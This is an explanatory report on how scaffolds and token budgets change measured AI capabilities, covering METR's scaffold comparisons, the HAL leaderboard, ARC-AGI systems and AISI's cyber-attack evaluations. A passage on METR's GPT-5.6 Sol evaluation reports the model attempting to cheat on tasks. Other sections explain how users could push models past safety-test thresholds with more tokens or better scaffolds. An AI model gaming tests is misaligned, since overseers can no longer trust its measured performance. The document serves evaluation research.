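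Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples, about what chance would give. Codex gave GPT-5 a longer horizon than Triframe in 14.5% of samples, so the evidence leans towards Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant. These are percentages of samples, not tasks, and they don't measure how much the horizons differed.

The commercial scaffolds might have needed more tokens than METR's. Jurkovic had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 a budget of 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Opus 4.5's score with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off as it used more tokens. He repeated that measurement with a budget of 32 million tokens. The preliminary estimate barely changed, and he concluded that the budget was probably not a large factor.

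The experiments could still have missed a moderate effect. METR had found some sensitivity to scaffolds when it moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. According to METR, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria on the older set of tasks, where o3's estimated horizon was 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect. On the new suite, o3's horizons under the two frameworks were almost equal, at 116 and 119 minutes. A difference as large as the one on the older tasks would matter for a model just below a danger threshold, though it is small compared with the differences between model generations.

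### Interactive products and later inventions

Claude Code and Codex are mainly interactive products. A programmer gives the agent a job, checks on it and corrects it. In METR's tests there was nobody to do this, and Jurkovic noticed behaviour that a user could easily have corrected. GPT-5 with Codex often ended a run with a short report that offered further help, even though there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code made a four-step plan, noticed at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. On a task that allowed only a limited number of queries to a function, Opus 4.5 used most of them in an automated script that didn't print the results.

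These failures count against the products in an autonomous test, but a criminal who uses Claude Code can supervise it just as a programmer does. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what a skilled person can do with a commercial scaffold. Jurkovic also thought minor changes, such as a prompt that discourages the agent from giving up early, could moderately improve the commercial scaffolds.

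He did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for use in Codex. It might do much better in that scaffold, though he doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling would still equal about three months of progress, since the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024 in METR's January figures.

METR had also tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, without seeing major improvements. Many people still found these results hard to believe. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical blog post from April 2026, argued that METR had tested neither product and had therefore underestimated the best agents since May 2025. The post was corrected after a reader pointed out the February comparison, but one author, who had attributed much of the improvement in AI programming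 during 2025 to scaffolds, called the result "really surprising". A reader was also surprised, because scores on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, vary a good deal between scaffolds.

METR now includes the commercial products Claude Code and Codex among the scaffolds it considers, along with ReAct and Triframe. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures before running the main test. This makes a poor choice of scaffold less likely to distort the published time horizon.

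Both experiments suggest that once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent, a general-purpose scaffold adds little on tasks such as programming. This may be partly because the model has learned in training to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which scaffolds once had to make it do. This may not hold for other tasks, since *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found gaps of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds on general-assistant questions.

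It also covers only scaffolds that existed at the time. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less formal research, contain no similar comparison since then. Repeating the experiment on newer models would be difficult because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats, so a new scaffold could considerably change the measured horizon of a model like this without making the model any better at the work.

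### Scaffold work or the next model

Researchers also disagree about whether scaffold work matters much when a better model is usually only months away. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a LessWrong forum post by a researcher who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argues that it does. An overhang here means a large elicitation gap. According to the post, companies hurry on to the next model before they have explored the current one, so untapped abilities accumulate. If a safety policy requires a company to stop when a model reaches a certain level on a test, the model's real abilities may already be far beyond that level.

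Several commenters on the post were sceptical. One cited METR's 2024 study, in which OpenAI's post-training achieved far more than METR's scaffold work. The same commenter said that on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real software bugs, Claude Opus 4 scored 67% with little more than a command-line tool, compared with 74% for the better result. The commenter doubted that even the best scaffold of the next three years would clearly help more than waiting six months for a better model.

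A critic of METR in the same discussion replied that METR is not in the business of building coding agents, and that companies develop products such as Claude Code for a reason. This is a fair objection to the 2024 study, in which a small team with limited access to GPT-4 competed with OpenAI's post-training. It is a weaker objection to the 2026 comparison, because the companies had built those scaffolds themselves. But neither study was designed to test how far new methods could take an old model, so neither addresses the post's broader claim that people will know much more in three years about how to use today's models. A good experiment would be one a commenter suggested, testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with the best possible elicitation, match current ones.

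How much a new scaffold helps may also depend on how much effort has already gone into that kind of task. Anthropic earns a lot of money from coding and has put much work into Claude Code. It put far less into Project Vend, an experiment in which a Claude model ran a small business and made many mistakes. Anthropic thought that better prompts and easier-to-use business tools could probably fix many of them. If so, a new scaffold should add least on programming tasks like METR's.

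Whether the next model will be better still matters little to the safety of a model already in use. The developer will test the next model separately, and a scaffold that adds 7 or 8 points can exceed the old model's safety margin even if the next model gains 20. The comparison matters more to an attacker, who will often do better by switching to a newer model than by building a scaffold. But improving the older model may be the better option if the newer one refuses harmful requests or if only the older one has open weights.

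One of the sceptical commenters made an exception for this kind of case. The commenter thought the overhang had probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of what a model can do on the tasks used in training. But they also found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation work could make models much more helpful to someone developing a biological weapon, and that open-weight models are therefore more dangerous than they seem.

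## Benchmark scores of one model under different scaffolds

METR found little difference between good general-purpose scaffolds on its own tasks, but the choice of scaffold matters far more on other benchmarks. A model may cost a hundred times as much to run in one scaffold as in another for the same accuracy. Outside teams have also raised released models' scores on a set of visual puzzles by 20 to 40 points.

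### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) publishes the accuracy and cost of AI agents on benchmarks and runs many models in more than one scaffold. In *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's results for 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. The benchmarks cover areas including software engineering, web browsing, search and scientific reasoning.

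HAL typically tests a model in a general scaffold and in a specialist one. In the general scaffold, the model takes every action, such as searching the internet, by writing and running Python code. Developers built most specialist scaffolds for particular benchmarks, although many are still quite general in design.

In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so they equate this saving to roughly two years of progress. Someone with a fixed budget could make about a hundred attempts instead of one.

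The effect on accuracy varied between benchmarks. On ScienceAgentBench, a scaffold that has the model debug its own code consistently made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, the set of questions for AI assistants, a scaffold called Open Deep Research improved some models and made others less accurate, more expensive or both. It also reshuffled their ranking. Gundlach and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.17, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. This means that about 58% of pairs of models kept their order, compared with an average of 50% for a random reshuffle.

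A tester therefore can't assume that a scaffold that barely helped one model will barely help the next. To estimate the most a model can do, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result.

They also used a regression to compare the influence of scaffolds with that of models. It started from the equation

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + b ln(cost) + error,

where p is an agent's accuracy, a takes a different value for each benchmark, and b measures how accuracy changes with spending. The left-hand side stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 94% to 95% counts nearly five times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Cost and benchmark alone gave an adjusted R² of 0.519. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the equation accounts for, and the adjustment subtracts a little for every added term. Gundlach and colleagues then added a term for each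 model and, in a separate regression, a term for each scaffold. The scaffold terms raised the adjusted R² more than the model terms did.

The regression suggests that scaffolds account for much of the variation in accuracy at a given cost, but it doesn't show that a better scaffold usually helps more than a better model. Better models tend to be more expensive, so the regression's cost term absorbs part of the difference between strong and weak models. Each model also has a single term for all the benchmarks, while most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which lets the scaffold terms fit each benchmark separately.

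Gundlach and colleagues call the work a first pass. The data include only a few scaffolds, and nearly every comparison uses HAL's general scaffold as the baseline. If the baseline had allowed no tools, many of the other scaffolds would have looked much better. Some specialist scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, meaning they exploit features of those tasks and would help less elsewhere. The data also can't show whether scaffolds have improved over time. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the guidance of the researchers, who have published the code.

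Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. This seems to conflict with METR's findings. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains its models inside that scaffold and adapts the two to each other, though their data can't confirm it. If so, someone who stole only the weights would not get the models' full performance. The researchers argue that companies may need to protect scaffolds as carefully as weights, and note that Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March.

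### Outside teams on the ARC-AGI puzzles

The ARC-AGI puzzles provide several examples of outsiders improving a model soon after its release. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, checks scores on an unpublished "semi-private" set. It also tested the puzzles in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, on members of the public. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, at least two people without training solved each one.

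In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a system that had GPT-4o write and refine many Python programs for each ARC-AGI puzzle and then selected the most promising. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the system solved 43% of the semi-private puzzles in the first version of the benchmark, compared with 5% for GPT-4o with a minimal prompt. Programs suit these puzzles well because a computer can run each one on the example pairs, and any program that produces a wrong grid must encode the wrong rule.

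Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, extended this approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His system tested the model's programs on the examples, kept the best ones and asked the model for variations on them, producing up to 500 programs per puzzle. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the system scored 53.6%, compared with 14% for the model alone. Two days after that post, OpenAI's o3 overtook both systems. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the compute (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

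Scaffolding also raised a model's score on ARC-AGI-2. On 20 November 2025 the company Poetiq announced a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In its *ARC Prize 2025 Results & Analysis*, ARC Prize (2025) confirmed that the system raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to about $31. Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own version that spends more compute on each puzzle, scored only 45% and cost $77.16 per puzzle (TechTalks, *Beyond raw intelligence*, 2025). A developer's most expensive configuration therefore doesn't necessarily get the best performance from its model.

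Poetiq's lead lasted only until December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. At its highest reasoning setting, the model scored 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% for $15.72, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a report on the release. Poetiq then ran GPT-5.2 in its own system and reported 75%. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes this as the company's own figure, not a result on the official semi-private test, and repeats Poetiq's statement that it made no adjustments for the new model. If the figure is right, the scaffold was still useful after a newer model had matched its first result.

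Johan Land, an independent researcher, went further still with a system that combined GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes how it works:

1. The models make up to 29 attempts at the puzzle. Eight use a text version of the grids, ten use an image and eleven write programs. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the rest.
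2. Three copies of GPT-5.2 act as judges. Each reads the reasoning behind every attempt and ranks its two preferred answers. A judge may also combine parts of several attempts into a new answer.
3. A judge's first choice gets two points and the second choice gets one. The system submits the two answers with the most points, since the benchmark allows two guesses.

On the semi-private set, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. That is 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.2 alone, at about 20 times the cost. Land also compares it with "Gemini 3 Pro" at 54%. He calls this a standalone model, but the leaderboard in his paper lists that score under Poetiq's system.

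| System | Underlying model's own score | Score with the system | Cost per puzzle, model alone and system | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 2024 (ARC-AGI-1) | GPT-4o: 5% | 43% | Not given | o3 passed it in December 2024 |
| Berman, December 2024 (ARC-AGI-1) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 14% | 53.6% | Not given | o3 passed it within two days of ARC Prize's post |
| Poetiq, November 2025 (ARC-AGI-2) | Gemini 3 Pro: 31% | 54% | $0.81 and $30.57 | GPT-5.2 roughly matched it in December 2025 |
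| Land, February 2026 (ARC-AGI-2) | GPT-5.2: 52.9%; Claude Opus 4.5: 37.6%; Gemini 3 Pro: 31% | 72.9% | $1.90 for GPT-5.2 and $38.99 | Had narrowed the gap when Land published |

Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.2, although ARC Prize did not announce the result until 3 February. He had designed the system around earlier models during the autumn, then switched to GPT-5.2. A full run on the public puzzles cost about $2,400. A rule requiring developers to retest after six months would not have caught an improvement that one person made within weeks.

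Land's published data show that most of the system's performance came from making many varied attempts. The public set has 167 test grids, because some puzzles have more than one. At least one attempt was correct for 144 of them, and the system solved 128. Land estimates that, compared with submitting the two most common answers, the judges added seven solutions by choosing among existing answers and one by writing new ones. Simple voting would therefore have solved about 120, or 72%. This resembles the result on programming problems, where simple retrying did as well as LATS.

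During development, Land also found that more prescriptive prompts worsened performance on the hardest puzzles. When he told the models to identify objects first, or to look for symmetry, they tended to converge on the same wrong answer. He didn't run a controlled experiment on this, but it suggests that testers won't always bring out more of a model's ability by writing a more elaborate prompt.

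The headline score comes from a single run, in which ARC Prize's privacy settings prevented the models from running and correcting their programs as they worked. OpenAI's interface was also unreliable during the run, which probably added to the cost. The system scored 76.1% on the public puzzles, which Land had used to tune it, at a cost of $19.69 per puzzle.

Newer models caught up quickly, but they may have gained more on this benchmark than on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour codes correctly without being told what they were, and concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training data.

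### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of short games without instructions. The agent must experiment to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, which can take many steps. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

The scaffolds differ in what information they keep from one step to the next. The "Standard harness" is the same for every company's models and keeps only the notes the model writes. The "Provider Adapter harness" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using them. In the Standard harness, if Astra works out a rule of the game but doesn't write it in its notes, it may have to work out the rule again.

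| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Gap in points | Total cost, Standard | Total cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
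| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. The Provider Adapter also cost less in every comparison. On games that both scaffolds solved at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens.

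ARC Prize got the higher scores by using context-management features that OpenAI had designed, whereas Greenblatt, Poetiq and Land invented new ways of using a model. OpenAI could therefore have used these features in its own tests before release. The gap between the scores shows how far an outside tester can underestimate a model by running it in a neutral scaffold. Neutral scaffolds are still useful for comparing models on equal terms. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%.

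ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third scaffold, PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. Astra wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the guards' patrols. A model that can do this builds part of its own scaffold, so an outsider may need to supply little more than a place to run code.

### Scaffolds and measured safety

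Developers also test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or tells users what they want to hear. They usually run these tests on the model alone. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026; first posted in March and revised in October) examined whether the results still hold when the model runs in a scaffold.

Gringras tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Meta's Llama 4, and analysed 60,112 answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds:

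| Configuration | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers the question once. | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model can use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad before it answers. | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy criticises the answer, and the first may revise it. | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. | 68.6% |

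The average effects of ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, but this may not mean that the models behaved less safely. Most of the questions were multiple-choice. The scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question up, so the copies of the model that worked on the parts were answering open-ended questions.

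To see how much the format matters, Gringras gave models a sample of the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose by 19.6 percentage points and the share of unbiased answers by 4.8. He scored the two formats differently, which may account for some of the difference.

The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't assume that a safety result for one model and scaffold holds for another pair, which is why Gringras recommends testing each configuration separately. If customers can put a model into any scaffold, its developer could test only the most common ones.

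Gringras attributes 0.5% of the variation in outcomes to the scaffold and 15.1% to the choice of benchmark. This is consistent with the results of Gundlach and colleagues, who compared scores for whole benchmarks and removed the differences between benchmarks before measuring the effect of scaffolds. Gringras analysed individual answers, which vary a great deal from question to question, so the scaffold accounts for a smaller share of the variation. Scaffolds also had opposite effects on different models, and these partly cancel out.

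He wrote his own simple versions of the scaffolds and did not test dangerous capabilities. He also used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, to build much of the software for the experiment. Map-reduce still lowered scores by 5.6 points when that model's results were excluded.

### Why scaffold effects differ so much

METR's null result can be right even though scaffolds made a large difference on HAL and ARC-AGI. METR compared commercial products against scaffolds that already gave the model tools and let it correct its mistakes. GPT-4o's 5% on the ARC puzzles came from a minimal prompt, so Greenblatt's gain includes the full benefit of writing and running programs. METR would also have found a larger improvement over a poor baseline such as AutoGPT.

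This may explain the conflicting results for Claude Code. METR compared it with a ReAct scaffold that suited Claude Opus 4.5, while HAL's comparisons used other scaffolds, including one that makes the model write Python for every action. The tasks also differed, and Claude Code may work particularly well on CORE-Bench tasks. Running all of these scaffolds on both sets of tasks would settle the question, but nobody has done so.

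Specialisation also matters. Land could choose his grid format, mix of attempts and judges' instructions to suit a single kind of puzzle. METR's agents had to handle tasks from several fields, and a trick that helps greatly with one kind of task barely changes an average across many kinds. So the higher ARC scores don't show that Poetiq's or Land's system would improve a model's work in general, and Land says he has no evidence of such an improvement.

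The ARC systems also spent more per task than the models alone, about 38 times as much for Poetiq and 20 times for Land, while METR gave both scaffolds the same token budget. Extra attempts help most when the good ones can be identified, and the examples in ARC puzzles provide a quick but imperfect check. ARC Prize expects that similar methods could make models more reliable in other fields if the model knows enough about the subject and its answers can be checked in some way.

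Some dangerous tasks meet those conditions. An attacker looking for a flaw in a program can run each candidate exploit to see whether it works, and Naptime made its large gains on this kind of task. Someone trying to produce a biological weapon may need weeks of laboratory work to check one step of a proposed method, so a scaffold that generates hundreds of candidates would help much less. If a developer bases a single safety margin on the small gains on METR's tasks, that margin could therefore be too small for hacking.

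## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets

The outside teams that raised ARC scores wrote new scaffolds and also spent far more on each puzzle. In 2026 AISI tested the effect of spending alone by keeping a simple scaffold and changing only the token budget. Models often did much better with more tokens, so a user can get better results from a released model than its testers did, just by paying for a longer run.

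### Longer runs and repeated attempts

A user can put extra tokens towards one longer run or several separate attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, twenty attempts give a 64% chance. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked.

Repeated attempts can't always replace a long run. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, no model completed the attack until it had at least 30 million tokens. Twenty attempts with 2.5 million tokens each would use 50 million in total, but all would probably fail.

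A long run soon exceeds the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. When the history gets too long, AISI has the model write a summary that replaces the older part, a technique called compaction.

One set of long runs gives the score at every smaller budget too. The tester records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded. The success rate at budget t is then

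S(t) = (number of runs that had succeeded by t tokens) / (total number of runs).

Suppose three of four runs succeed, after 1, 8 and 40 million tokens. The success rate is 25% at a budget of 2.5 million, 50% at 10 million and 75% at 50 million. AISI calls the graph of S(t) a capability curve. METR (2026) points out in a note on measuring agents' ability that calculating the rates from one set of runs isn't quite the same as running separate tests at each budget. An agent told it has only 2.5 million tokens may work differently from one told it has 50 million.

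### The first results on hacking tasks

AISI published its first results in March 2026 with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, extra budget had rarely changed results until late 2025, because many models could not stay on task for long. In the new tests, AISI allowed agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed them up to 1,000 turns. Models released in November 2025 benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

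Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Going from 1 to 2 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 25 to 50 million, which took 25 times as many additional tokens. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely and that the results might not apply outside hacking.

AISI found the same pattern on longer simulated attacks. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

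New models still made a bigger difference than larger token budgets. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8, a difference of 8.1 steps. A 59% gain from a larger budget would add about six steps to Opus 4.6's average. But users can buy more tokens the same day, without waiting for a new model.

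The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. An earlier version, which AISI tested before release, had not completed Cooling Tower. Both simulations use small networks with no active defenders, and the agent starts with access to the network, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

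### Seven benchmarks

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied how far these gains extend beyond hacking. They ran six models on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. Adding AISI's existing hacking data brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks. On the five new benchmarks, every model ran in the same ReAct scaffold, with compaction, and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the scaffold showed the model whether each answer was correct.

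The table shows what larger budgets added on these five benchmarks, averaged over the six models. The last column shows the effect of dividing the larger budget among ten separate runs, where one success was enough, instead of using it all on one run.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain from larger budget | Further gain from ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 2.8 points |
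| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 18.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 6.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 2.8 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 28.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large token budgets on them. AISI reported in July that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these benchmarks by about 25%. McFadyen and colleagues started from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, when models had made most of that gain. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems and varied a lot between models.

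HealthBench is the clearest exception, since all six models plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens. They had no tools for checking their answers, and almost every run ended before using its full budget because the scaffold stopped a model once it had given equivalent answers three times in a row. The plateau therefore shows that these agents ran out of new answers, but not what they could have done with 10 million tokens of research.

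Ten runs raised the chance of getting at least one good medical answer, but a user would have to know which answer was good. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a model's first or last answer instead of its best, scores fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

On AISI's 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had stopped because it was too weak, and Mythos Preview had stopped because it was already completing most of the steps.

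Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. They gained less from separate attempts, and on FrontierMath three of the newest models did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The paper describes its results as a conservative lower bound, because a better scaffold might get better results from the same number of tokens.

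Hitting the token limit doesn't always mean that a model needed more tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that reached its limit on about 81% of the hacking tasks it failed on one benchmark. Substantially larger budgets hardly improved its success rate, since it mostly spent tokens without getting closer to a solution. Raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens also made little difference in METR's test of Claude Code.

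### What a test capped at 2.5 million tokens misses

AISI normally allows 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress in hacking, so that it can compare models over time. In July, it estimated that with 50 million tokens, the leading models' 80% time horizon is about 14 hours instead of 2.

The limit matters most for long tasks because they take more tokens. Across 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to complete it. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI expects a week's work to take billions. GPT-5.5 always solved five of AISI's six longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, but it solved the sixth on every attempt only when AISI removed the limit.

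The same effect can change whether the margin rule requires precautions. Suppose the danger threshold is a 25% success rate on a set of hacking tasks and the margin is 10 points, so precautions start at 15%. The developer allows 2.5 million tokens per task, measures a 7% success rate, and releases the model without precautions.

A user can afford 50 million tokens. In March, AISI gave the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by the same amount, the increase is 25 / log₂(25), or about 5.4 percentage points, per doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes log₂(20), or about 4.3 doublings, and adds 23 points. The model now succeeds 30% of the time, which is over the threshold, with the same weights and scaffold as before.

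This user needs little money. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testers pay more because they run every task several times. At that average, the 535 runs per model in AISI's full set of short hacking tasks would cost over $5,000. An attacker with the same amount could spend all of it on one target.

The effect can also be expressed in terms of training compute, as Davidson and colleagues did for other enhancements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, estimates in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as many tokens to do equally well. At that rate, using 20 times the tokens is equivalent to using about 8.5 times the training compute. The rate varies between tasks, and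 larger models gain more per token on long tasks.

The 14-hour estimate is less certain than the evidence that larger budgets help. In May, the longest task in AISI's set would have taken a person 12 hours, and only six tasks would have taken eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. AISI also said in May that success rates without the 2.5-million-token limit were too high to calculate a time horizon. Its July estimate comes from a penalised fit, a statistical method that avoids extreme values when a model solves nearly every task.

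A sevenfold rise in the time horizon is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's software tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI models, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the same is true of hacking tasks, the rise from 2 to 14 hours is a bigger improvement than a sevenfold rise would be for a weaker model.

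The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released in the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. The gap between results at the two budgets is therefore growing, and so is the margin needed to cover it. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, which is not visible in AISI's averages.

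### How fast prices fall

A run of 50 million tokens costs $10, so cost will stop few people from using that many. Cost matters more for tasks that need billions of tokens. If tokens get cheaper, a model could become more capable in practice because people could afford longer runs.

Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower decline of about 40% a year in the price per token between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for the models' capability, with a plausible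 range of roughly 10% to 59%.

The last column of the table shows how long the price of tokens would take to fall twentyfold at each rate. At that point, 50 million tokens would cost as much as 2.5 million did at the start.

| Estimate | What became cheaper | Rate | Time for a twentyfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same model | Tokens from one model | 7% a year | About 43 years |
| Zhu, same capability | Tokens from equally capable models | 40% a year | About 6 years |
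| Gundlach and colleagues | Reaching a given benchmark score | 5 to 10 times a year | 16 to 22 months |
| Emberson and Roodman (2026), cited by Zhu | Completing a task | About 13 times a year | 14 months |

The estimates of faster price declines follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. The estimates and the index also cover different periods, and in Zhu's data, capability-adjusted prices did not fall between January and July 2026.

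Prices per completed task are even less certain because a cheap model may need more tokens or more attempts. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, the cost per success ranged from about $11 to $93 across three models, and the model with the lowest token price did not have the lowest cost per success. Zhu found no clear fall in the price per task, but he had token counts from only one point in time and had to assume they applied to earlier months. His data included only 14 of the 87 models that determine Emberson and Roodman's result, so he could not test their estimate.

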